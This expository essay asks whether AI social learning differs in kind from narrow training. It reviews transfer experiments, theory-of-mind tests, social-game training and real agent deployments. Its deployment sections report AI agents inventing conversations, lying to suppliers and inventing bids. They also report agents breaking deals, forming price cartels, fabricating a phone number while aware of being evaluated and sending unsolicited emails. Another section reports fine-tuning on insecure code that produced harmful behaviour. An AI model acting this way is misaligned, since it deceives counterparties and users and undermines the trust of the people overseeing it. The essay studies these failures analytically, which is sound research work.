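*NormGym* can't show which part of a model's training helped it in the café, because developers had trained each model on many things. An experiment can test the effect of one kind of training by changing only that. Researchers take two copies of a model, train one further on mathematics, and give both the same tests, some in mathematics and some involving people. Apart from chance, any difference in scores must come from the extra training. Correlations between benchmarks can't isolate the cause.

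Training on one kind of task transfers to a second kind when it improves performance on the second. If social tasks need concepts that models don't learn from narrow tasks, training in mathematics should do little for social skill, while practice at one social task should help with others.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on mathematics problems. They trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning, to reproduce a larger model's worked solutions. They trained another by reinforcement learning, in which the model generated its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

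| | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Coding, science, medicine and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, common sense and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but its four listed scores average 51.0.) Both copies got much better at mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning more than halved the scores in the last row.

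Better reasoning may explain less of the gains outside mathematics than it seems to. The planning score rose from 10.7 to at least 65 with either method, and more than half of the reinforcement-learning gain in the last row came from one test on which the original model scored 10. A base model, which has had only pretraining, often fails a test because it doesn't answer in the expected form, and almost any further training might fix that. Also, none of the twelve tests measures social skill.

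Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used the same problems to train the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B. Reinforcement learning made both better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved where the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues explain this by supposing that a model already has a stock of strategies and that training changes how often it uses each one. Let *S* be the strategies that training favours and *M* the ones that work on a new task. In an idealised limit, the trained model picks a working strategy with probability

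$$P_{\text{after}} = \frac{p(S \cap M)}{p(S)}$$

where *p* is how often the original model would have used those strategies. Suppose a supplier complains about a late payment. The shop's agent would originally work out who is right 40% of the time, ask what the matter is 20% of the time, and otherwise apologise. If training in mathematics favours working things out and asking questions, the agent will end up asking one time in three and never apologising. With a supplier who wants to be asked, its success rises from 20% to 33%. With one who wants an apology, it falls from 40% to zero.

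Real training doesn't go that far, but it seems to narrow the range of strategies a model uses. On 240 questions, the Qwen model's average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. If this account is right, training in mathematics neither gives a model the concept of an apology nor removes it, and whether the training helps in the town depends on what the suppliers like.

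### Reasoning about what others believe

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. Someone who says that Sally will look for it in the basket understands that she can have a false belief.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on three such benchmarks. HiToM nests beliefs up to four deep (what Ann thinks Bob thinks, and so on), ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states. Some of the models were reasoning models, which developers have trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

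| | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69% | 78% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 55% | 75% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59% | 73% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning on | 68% | 71% | 78% |

More reasoning could lower scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 84% on HiToM, a theory-of-mind test, at its lowest effort setting and 69% at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that theory of mind requires abilities that current reasoning methods don't develop.

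A limit on answer length may explain some of these results. The team limited answers to 2,048 tokens where it could, which is roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so the limit may have cut the model off before it reached an answer. When the team made Qwen3-8B stop thinking after 1,500 tokens and answer, its score rose from 48% to 71%, as one would expect if unfinished answers were the problem. The limit explains less about ToMATO, where the non-reasoning model scored higher in every comparison and the errors were less concentrated in long answers.

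These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of training. The two Qwen rows come from the same set of parameters, so they show the effect of thinking at length. DeepSeek's two models differ in more than their training on mathematics.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn were more favourable to reasoning models in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026). Small changes to false-belief stories had once made GPT-3 fail, so they wrote new stories with similar changes, which no model could have seen in training. Reasoning models handled such changes better. De Haan and colleagues think these models find the right answer more reliably, but doubt that they have a fundamentally new way of reasoning about minds. That fits a difference of degree, though their comparisons weren't controlled either.

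*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) found that small models trained directly on theory of mind improved on the kind of question they practised but failed when its structure changed. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) is more encouraging about the method, since reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning in every setting, by 2 points on conversations and over 10 when the material included images. But answering questions about people can itself be a narrow task, and neither result suggests that a model trained on theory-of-mind stories would notice when it had offended someone.

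### Calculation and cooperation

Reasoning well can also make an agent less cooperative. Suppose four players in a public goods game have £10 each. The organiser doubles whatever they put into a common pot and shares it equally among them. If everyone gives everything, each ends up with £20. But a player gets back only 50p for each pound she gives, so she always ends up with more money by keeping it.

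*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning language models become free-riders in such games, leaving the others to contribute. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also compares reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same families on cooperation and punishment.

Keeping the money isn't a mistake if the game is played once, so free-riding there could be a sign that an ability has transferred. It would be a mistake in the shop, where suppliers would remember it. A fair test of social competence would therefore have to check whether a model stops free-riding once its reputation is at stake.

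### Games that improve mathematics

Training on social tasks may also improve performance on narrow ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation, then gave them eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Qwen3-4B-Base's average rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the self-play included no mathematics problems.

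This is weak evidence that social experience improves reasoning. Poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, so the other two games added only about a point. A language model used to identify patterns of thought detected case-by-case analysis in 72% of the game records and 71% of the mathematics solutions late in training. A player who considers what happens if she folds, and then what happens if she calls, is practising this kind of analysis, which also helps with equations. Models that had already received further training gained much less: 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 for a DeepSeek model trained on reasoning. Much of the larger gain may therefore again come from fixing simple faults in a base model.

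Liu and colleagues also tested the models on a game called Truth and Deception. Training on tic-tac-toe raised the win rate from 50% to 80%, and training on negotiation raised it to 83%. But a model that had learned to follow instructions, without any of this practice at games, won 76%. The gain from tic-tac-toe therefore gives only limited support to the view that one general capability covers both narrow and social tasks.

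*MARO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains models on a more social game, a murder mystery in which characters question one another, gather clues and vote on who did it. The method rewards every action of a player who achieves its goal, and balances the numbers of winners and losers in the training data. Cai and colleagues report that this training also improved the models' mathematics and instruction following. These gains can't come from correcting a base model's faults, because the models had already learned to follow instructions.

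### From one social game to another

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on three games with hidden roles. In one, Werewolves, villagers have to work out which of them are secretly killing the others. The model first imitated stronger models' winning turns, then learned by reinforcement learning, with a win or loss as its reward. These are its win rates against a much stronger model, Gemma-3-27B:

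| | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three training games | 33% | 57% | 81% |
| Three new games with hidden roles | 39% | 40% | 54% |

The 54% overstates the method's typical result because it comes from the best point in the main run. A repeat run reached 51% and then fell to 38%, while ten runs with a lighter version of the method averaged 46%.

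What the model learned also depended on its role. As a member of the majority looking for the culprit, it learned to coordinate votes, and across all six games its win rate against an opponent it had never played rose from 41% to 57%. As the culprit, it improved from 52% to 74% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against the new opponent. Apparently it had learned which lies work on Gemma. This is the problem of conventions again, since skill at deceiving one opponent may not help against another.

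The training also carried over partly to ordinary conversation. He and colleagues had the model play an assistant with a reason to hide bad news. Outright falsehoods fell from 62% of dialogues before training to 47% after imitation and 31% after reinforcement learning. But during reinforcement learning, partial lies such as evasive answers rose from 27% to 45%, so the share of truthful responses hardly changed.

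*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a model of the same size that practised six kinds of bargaining and coordination, such as haggling over second-hand goods. It matched or beat the GPT-5 family in the domains it had practised. Practice at one game improved play at others with a similar structure, and practice at a game that involved many issues improved play at nearly all the others, but practice at a game unlike the rest didn't carry over.

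Transfer between social tasks depends on how similar the tasks are, just as it does between narrow tasks. This is evidence against the idea that all social tasks draw on concepts that narrow tasks lack, because practice at any of them should then help at least a little with the others. Training on *NormGym*'s exercises also didn't help much in the full game.

### Agents that watch experts

Agents could also learn how to learn from people, which would help them in any community. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) put beginner agents in a grid world with experts. All the agents had to visit tiles in a hidden order, gaining 1 point for each correct tile and losing 1.5 for each wrong one. The experts had no incentive to teach, but the beginners could see them.

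Standard reinforcement learning made no use of the experts. In its simplest form, it changes the agent's parameters θ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t$$

where π is the probability of the action *a* that the agent took in situation *s*, and *R* is the reward that followed. If the agent earned nothing, every term is zero, whatever an expert did in front of it.

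Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the agent to predict what it would see next. To predict well, it had to anticipate the expert, so it learned from watching even when it earned no reward. Most of these agents eventually outscored the experts by letting the experts find the order and incur the penalties before following them. They also did well in unfamiliar mazes with new experts. An agent that trained partly alone and partly with others did better by itself than agents that had trained only alone, so social learning helped with a solitary task.

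The method has not yet worked in a richer world. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, tried it in a game like Minecraft with 22 possible achievements. Agents averaged 15.44 achievements whether or not they could see an expert, but the expert averaged only 15.84, so they had little to learn from it. Ye and colleagues trained learners that could see the expert throughout, for only the first 50 steps, or never. They scored the benefit of watching as the average gain of the first two groups over the third, divided by the expert's own result. A learner that matched the expert in both conditions where it could see the expert would have scored about 0.025, which is within the margin of error of 0.08, so the experiment couldn't have detected a learner that had absorbed everything the expert knew. Agents did use crafting tables that others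 had built about 90% of the time, so they benefited from the other agents' work without learning from them.

### Insecure code and bad conduct

Training on a narrow task can affect social behaviour in surprising and unwanted ways. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on code with security flaws. The models then responded in toxic and harmful ways to ordinary prompts unrelated to code. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the requests gave an educational purpose.

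That last control suggests that the models learned more than a coding habit. Writing flawed code helps a user who asks for it for a security class, but betrays one who doesn't know about the flaws. If that context makes the difference, the training presumably affects some representation (a pattern of internal activity) that the model uses both for writing code and for treating people well or badly. Training on a narrow task could then also change social behaviour.

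But a representation shared between two tasks doesn't guarantee competence at both. Suppose tact depends on goodwill, which also affects coding, and on knowledge of the people involved, and that an agent's tact is only as high as the lower of the two. An agent with 6 for goodwill and 3 for knowledge has 3 for tact. Raising its goodwill to 9 leaves its tact at 3, while lowering its goodwill to 1 reduces its tact to 1. Bad training in code could therefore ruin the agent's relationship with the egg man, even though good training in code wouldn't teach it anything about him.

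Studies of models' internals also give little reason to expect training on mathematics to give a model new social concepts. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning shifted their model's internal activity less than supervised fine-tuning did. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training with verifiable rewards improves a model by changing its final outputs, without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. If practice at arithmetic doesn't change even that, it is unlikely to teach a model the concept of an insult, and it should leave intact whatever the model learned about insults in pretraining.

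### Which combinations researchers have tested

The table rates the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. "None" means no experiment described above tested that combination.

| Training | Tests of mathematics and science | Questions about beliefs | Games with other agents | An unfamiliar community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Good: large gains in mathematics, mixed results elsewhere | Weak: mixed results from comparing models | Weak: free-riding, from comparing models | None |
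| Tic-tac-toe and poker | Good: large gains for base models, small for others | None | Weak: one game of deception, one base model | None |
| Negotiation and hidden roles | Weak: gains from one murder-mystery game | None | Good: gains mostly in similar games | None |
| Questions about beliefs | None | Weak: gains mostly on similar questions | None | None |
| *NormGym*'s exercises | None | None | None | Weak: 7 successes in 51 episodes |

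The controlled experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may transfer more. The most important gap for the shop is in the top right corner. Someone could fill it by running *NormGym* on a model before and after further training in mathematics. The model would have to be strong, because the small open models succeeded so rarely that a gain or loss would be hard to see.

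## How models perform in real markets and among real people

The residents in *NormGym* follow scripts, and the opponents in most of the game experiments are other models. Since 2025, a few companies have put models in charge of small businesses, where customers and employees can do things that no experimenter planned. Some of these businesses are shops, so they are similar to the example of the agent in an unfamiliar town. The experiments are poorly controlled because each has one agent in one place and the organisers keep changing the set-up. They are better for finding out what goes wrong than for measuring how much a model has improved.

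### A fridge in the lunchroom

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked over Slack with its customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. Staff at Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

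Claudius was good at research. When someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It also refused orders for sensitive items and set up a pre-order service when a customer suggested one. But it handled money badly, and the shop made a loss. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. When tungsten cubes became popular in the office, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them for less than it had paid.

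Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, and at that rate a drink that costs the shop $2 and normally sells for $2.50 loses 12.5 cents instead of earning 50. When an employee pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Claudius could follow the argument and state a sensible policy but, like GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes, it didn't act on what it had worked out.

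The strangest episode began on 31 March. Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security staff, and it later invented a meeting in which they explained its behaviour as an April Fool's joke. A supplier in a real town would probably have stopped dealing with Claudius before the episode ended. Anthropic doesn't know what caused it.

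### Checklists and a chief executive

In the second phase, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 took over the business, which expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on.

Better models may not explain all of the improvement, because Claudius's tools and procedures changed too. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic thought one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check both the price and the delivery date of a new product with its research tools before quoting either. Prices rose and promised deliveries got slower, but both became more realistic.

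Anthropic and Andon Labs also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose discipline, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved about 89% of requests for lenient treatment, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it was likely to approve Claudius's mistakes.

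By the later months, the customers, who were Anthropic's staff, had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. That would have raised profits even if the agent had learned nothing. Separating these causes would require testing Sonnet 3.7 with the new procedures and Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, using customers who were new to both.

A checklist prevents only the mistakes that its writers anticipated. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were enthusiastic. Their draft covered 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the difference settled in cash, so a rise to $0.80 would have cost the shop $60. They cancelled after another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Another time, Claudius responded to a report of shoplifting by trying to hire the person who reported it as a security officer for $10 an hour, well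 below California's minimum wage.

The agents had trouble noticing that a friendly request might need checking. Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain these failures, because onion futures and minimum wages are both well documented and the agents backed down as soon as someone mentioned the problem. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius believed it, and after a further suggestion it announced that Mihir was now chief executive. The physicists in Collins's fieldwork ignored a paper partly because of who had written it and where. Claudius seems to have made little use of this kind of information.

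The same weakness has appeared elsewhere. Clark reports in *Import AI 447* that twenty researchers spent a couple of weeks trying to trick agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi 2.5, and found that the agents generally carried out strangers' requests.

Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Assistant and shopkeeper are both social roles, but a habit that suits one can do serious harm in the other. This makes it harder to say whether learning to act in society differs from learning a narrow task in kind or only in degree. The difference may seem to be one of kind, because more of the same training would not fix the problem and might make it worse, but a developer could use existing methods to train the different attitude to customers that the shop needed.

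### A vending machine for a simulated year

Andon Labs also tests models in simulation, where it can repeat the same year several times. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs. TechFeed reports that each model starts with $500 and that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score below for Claude Opus 5 also comes from TechFeed, and the other two models' scores come from Futurism.

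| | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | just over $8,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| A strong human strategy, as Andon Labs estimates it | about $63,000 |

Opus 5 topped the leaderboard in July 2026, earning about 18% of the human figure. That figure is Andon Labs' estimate of what a good strategy could earn and isn't based on people playing through the year, so the size of the gap between the model and people is uncertain.

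The models' conduct has changed as well as their scores. GPT-5.1 seems to have done poorly because it trusted its suppliers too much. It paid one before it had an order specification, and that supplier had gone out of business. Some later models have deceived others. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

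Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception seen in those models. Opus 4.8 also earned less than they did. This may be because it was a weaker agent rather than because it was more honest, since it also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test of spatial reasoning in which honesty has no obvious role.

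Even if lying is profitable in the simulation, the scoring may be the reason. Only the final balance counts, so a supplier's resentment matters only if it costs the agent money before the year ends. In the earlier calculation, whether honesty was profitable depended on the chance of another order. That chance is zero in the last week of December, so an agent optimizing only for its score has no reason to pay its last supplier. A shop with a three-year lease would still need that supplier in January.

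In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In a July 2026 round, the agents knew their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were, because they used human pseudonyms. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Some news reports give $11,182 as Opus 5's result in this contest, but TechFeed lists that as its score for running the business alone. Opus 5 was well ahead of other models when it ran the business alone but came second against live rivals, though the $400 gap between first and second could easily be luck.

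The agents soon began to coordinate their prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. To do this, a model has to understand what the others expect, persuade them to hold their prices, and see what it would gain by cheating. It would struggle to do so without a concept of an agreement. The town would not want its new shopkeeper to behave this way, but the results count against the representational claim, at least for bargaining among AI agents.

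### Luna's employees

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines run by AI agents, all in the offices of AI companies or firms close to the industry. Their customers were unusual in that they were office workers who knew about language models. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop for the general public. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also placed large, unnecessary orders and made mistakes with the staff's schedules. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

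After about five months, the shop run by Andon Labs' AI agent Luna had taken in about $20,000 and had just over $60,000 of its budget left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Andon Labs' bill from Anthropic for the AI alone was about as much as the shop's revenue. Luna was asking $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25, and customers could look up the usual price on their phones.

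New shops often lose money under human managers too, and Andon Labs didn't run a second shop under a person for comparison. The founders also planned to switch to better models as they came out, so the result can't be attributed to any one version. The shop also doesn't test everything in the earlier example. An employee said that many of the products came from Amazon, which delivers without first judging the shopkeeper.

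Luna's dealings with its staff are more informative than its accounts. It wrote friendly messages, granted days off generously and let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law unless the employees checked that it did. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote, and somebody had to remind it before the dismissal, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

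An attendance policy that nobody enforces isn't yet a norm. An employee who had come in late many times without consequences could reasonably conclude that lateness was acceptable, and would then see the dismissal as a change in the rules. Unlike the newcomer in *NormGym*, Luna had to sanction others. It could write a reasonable rule but didn't retain it long enough to apply it consistently, which fits the view that models mainly lack the ability to learn on the job.

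Better memory would not settle how strict a manager should be, though. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, welcomes Luna's kindness to its employees but says that more ruthless models made more money in tests. The owner, staff and customers would score the same manager differently, and no program can decide whose score should count.

### Two weeks of trading

A trader's score seems much less ambiguous. In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks in a contest called Alpha Arena. Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22%, and four of the six lost money.

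If none of the six traders had any skill, and each one's result varied around zero by chance with a standard deviation of 20%, the best of them would gain about 25% on average. A 22% gain for the winner is therefore about what luck alone would produce.

Nor would a short contest reveal a trader who really was good. Let μ be the trader's average advantage over the market per year, and σ the standard deviation of its yearly result. After *T* years, skill has contributed μ*T* and luck typically about σ√*T*. For skill to be at least twice as large as luck, a common rough standard,

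$$\mu T \ge 2\sigma\sqrt{T}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad T \ge \frac{4\sigma^2}{\mu^2}$$

A trader who beats the market by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 20, would be exceptional, but would still need a 16-year record to distinguish skill from luck. Over two and a half weeks, skill would add about half a percentage point, while luck would typically move the result by four or five points in either direction.

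Entering many copies in the same contest wouldn't help much, since they would probably hold similar positions and win or lose together. Waiting doesn't solve the problem either, because developers replace their models within months and traders gradually eliminate any pattern that becomes widely known. We can learn a little more from a large loss than from a gain, because a model that loses most of its money in two weeks has probably taken too much risk, however well it predicts prices.

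Simulated marketplaces avoid this problem because researchers can run them repeatedly and calculate what the best outcome would have been. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025), agents that act for customers search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and make payments. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search was easy, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All of them tended to accept the first proposal they received, so businesses gained 10 to 30 times as much from replying quickly as from offering better quality.

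A rule requiring buyers to compare three offers, like the compulsory price check in Project Vend, might fix this, but the businesses would adapt. Sellers will invest in speed if buyers take the first offer, and a seller facing buyers who wait for three could send all three under different names. The simulation shows a fault in today's buyers, while a learner in a market has to keep up with sellers who have noticed that fault.

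### Predicting elections and changing minds

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not greatly surpass trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that chance limits how well anyone can do at such tasks, and that trained people are already close to that limit.

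Suppose, for example, that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). A perfect forecaster, who says 70%, has an expected score of 0.21, while a decent one who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. Knowing the true probability would therefore reduce the decent forecaster's expected error by less than 5%. The expected gap between the two would be twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions of this sort.

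In October 2025, superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier tournaments, were still ahead of language models on ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's trend line showed models catching up around the end of 2026. A year-old lead is weak evidence about today's strongest models, and catching up would not refute a prediction that AI won't be *greatly* better. If both sides are near a limit set by chance, a tie would reflect how predictable elections are and would be hardly any evidence about whether social learning is special. Predicting an election is also mostly a matter of observing, which a forecaster can do well without any voter knowing about her.

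Persuasion is a more direct test, because the other person responds. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This is strong evidence against the prediction if persuasion is defined broadly. It less clearly refutes the narrower version, because people who give to charity lose money but often want to give, so a donation isn't obviously against their interests.

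The result also seems at odds with the behavior of Claudius, which gave away a tungsten cube because people asked politely. Models may be better at persuading than at resisting persuasion. A model asking for a donation has one fixed goal, and the person it talks to has little reason to trick it, whereas Claudius had to please its customers while protecting its profit margins from them.

A test of a single conversation also doesn't measure what happens when the persuader comes back. Suppose one canvasser persuades 100 households to give £20, and all of them give again every year. Another persuades 300, but 90% of them feel afterwards that they were pushed and never give again. The second canvasser is ahead after three years, with £7,200 against £6,000, but behind after four, with £7,800 against £8,000. These figures leave out any donations lost because the 270 households that felt pushed talked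 to their neighbours. The persuasion result doesn't suggest that the AI's donors regretted giving. But a test that ends with the donation would rank these two canvassers in the wrong order for a charity that plans to return to the same households for four years or more.

### An app, some emails and an easy mark

Other deployments test whether an agent can finish a long task outside the lab. Kapoor and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent had to handle certificates, a privacy policy and compliance forms, and the app had to pass a review the agent didn't control. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

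People had to intervene five times. Four were because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and one was because the agent couldn't find login details it had already received. The project cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being prompted, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

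The agent made up a phone number for Apple's review form, though it could have asked for a real one, as it had asked for help with the login details. It knew that it was being evaluated and that avoidable requests for help would count against it, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. Apple still approved the app, which also had a sound switch that does nothing. The agent had to get through review only once, and the review was not very thorough. The reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would have handled an argument with them.

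The invented number might also have harmed the researchers, who owned the developer account and would have had to answer for the number if Apple had noticed. In the AI Village, a public project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals together, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. An annoyed recipient would probably lose respect for the organisers, or for AI agents generally, rather than for the particular agent that wrote to them. An agent can't learn to protect its reputation if the consequences of losing it always fall on other people.

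None of these deployments measured how an agent's reputation developed over months. Project Vend and Andon Market both ran long enough, but the published results concern profits, discounts and memorable mistakes. They don't cover whether customers came to rely more on the agent's word, or whether a supplier ever gave it better terms because it had always paid on time.

Claudius came closest to having a reputation in these accounts, as easy to take advantage of among Anthropic's staff. Employees kept pressing it for bargains and inventing new tricks, which suggests that they had learned from experience and from one another what they could get away with. They eventually eased off, but Anthropic attributes this to the novelty wearing off, so we can't say that Claudius had earned more respect.

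## Tests that would separate kind from degree

A shop like Claudius's differs from a coding test in dozens of ways, so we can't tell from its failures whether the social part of the job makes it hard. A controlled test would pair a social task with a narrow one that is otherwise the same, then track the gap between the two scores as models improve. Each view of social learning implies something different about that gap.

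| If this is right | The gap should |
|---|---|
| Social life needs concepts that narrow training doesn't supply | Stay or widen as models get better at narrow tasks |
| One general capability covers both | Close with scale |
| Models mainly lack learning on the job | Stay as models get larger, then close once they retain what they learn |
| Competence requires membership | Close only when others recognise the agent and can hold it to account |

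All four views are compatible with a gap today, so a single comparison does little to distinguish them. The formal claim isn't in the table because it is about proofs rather than scores.

### What else makes social tasks hard

Social tasks also tend to differ from benchmarks in ways unrelated to people. Any of these differences could produce a gap, so an experimenter has to eliminate them.

| Confound | Control |
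|---|---|
| Length: a reputation takes months to build | Use the same number of steps and the same memory for both tasks |
| Sparse feedback: unhappy customers leave in silence | Match how often penalties come, how late and how clearly |
| Unclear goals: nobody defines a well-run shop | State the same goal in both tasks, or hide it in both |
| Missing private information: a supplier hides that she is short of cash | Check that a person with only the agent's information can succeed, and tell the agent the hidden facts in some runs |
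| Contamination: the narrow test, or something like it, is in the training data | Write both tests from scratch and keep them private |

Contamination raises the narrow score, whereas the other confounds lower the social one. If a model has practised for the narrow test, a new social test will look harder than it is. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects contamination in its first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of puzzles where the model works out a rule from a few coloured grids, given to it as numbers. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning used the benchmark's colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues warn that benchmark scores may also understate what a system can do once deployed.

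### The same rule with and without sanctions

The most direct design uses matched pairs of tasks with the same hidden rule, where physics enforces the rule in one task and a community enforces it in the other. *NormGym* would be a good starting point because its agents can make a forbidden move and are sanctioned only afterwards, which keeps what is possible separate from what the community permits.

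1. Choose a rule, such as "don't leave by the bottom door".
2. In the social version, anyone who uses that door gets a public red cross and loses 20 points.
3. In the physical version, the door has faulty wiring. Anyone who uses it gets a shock, which appears as the same red cross and costs the same 20 points.
4. Put other figures in both versions and have them make identical moves. They are customers in the social version and delivery robots in the physical one.
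5. Give the model the same number of steps and the same memory in each version, then score it on new errands.
6. In some runs, tell the model the rule, to check that both versions are equally easy to carry out.

More complicated norms can also have physical counterparts. A sensor could stop people in orange shirts from using a door, and a counter could work only when customers stand on the right floor plates.

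Both versions should also include harmless habits that nobody enforces, so that a model can't succeed by copying everything it sees. In an example from *Reading the Room*, the enforced norm is to use a smiley face, while individual residents happen to write in lower case or use exclamation marks. The measure of over-imitation is how often the newcomer copies these habits. *NormGym* ran a small check of the same kind on the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly, giving all the residents an extra, unenforced habit. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm.

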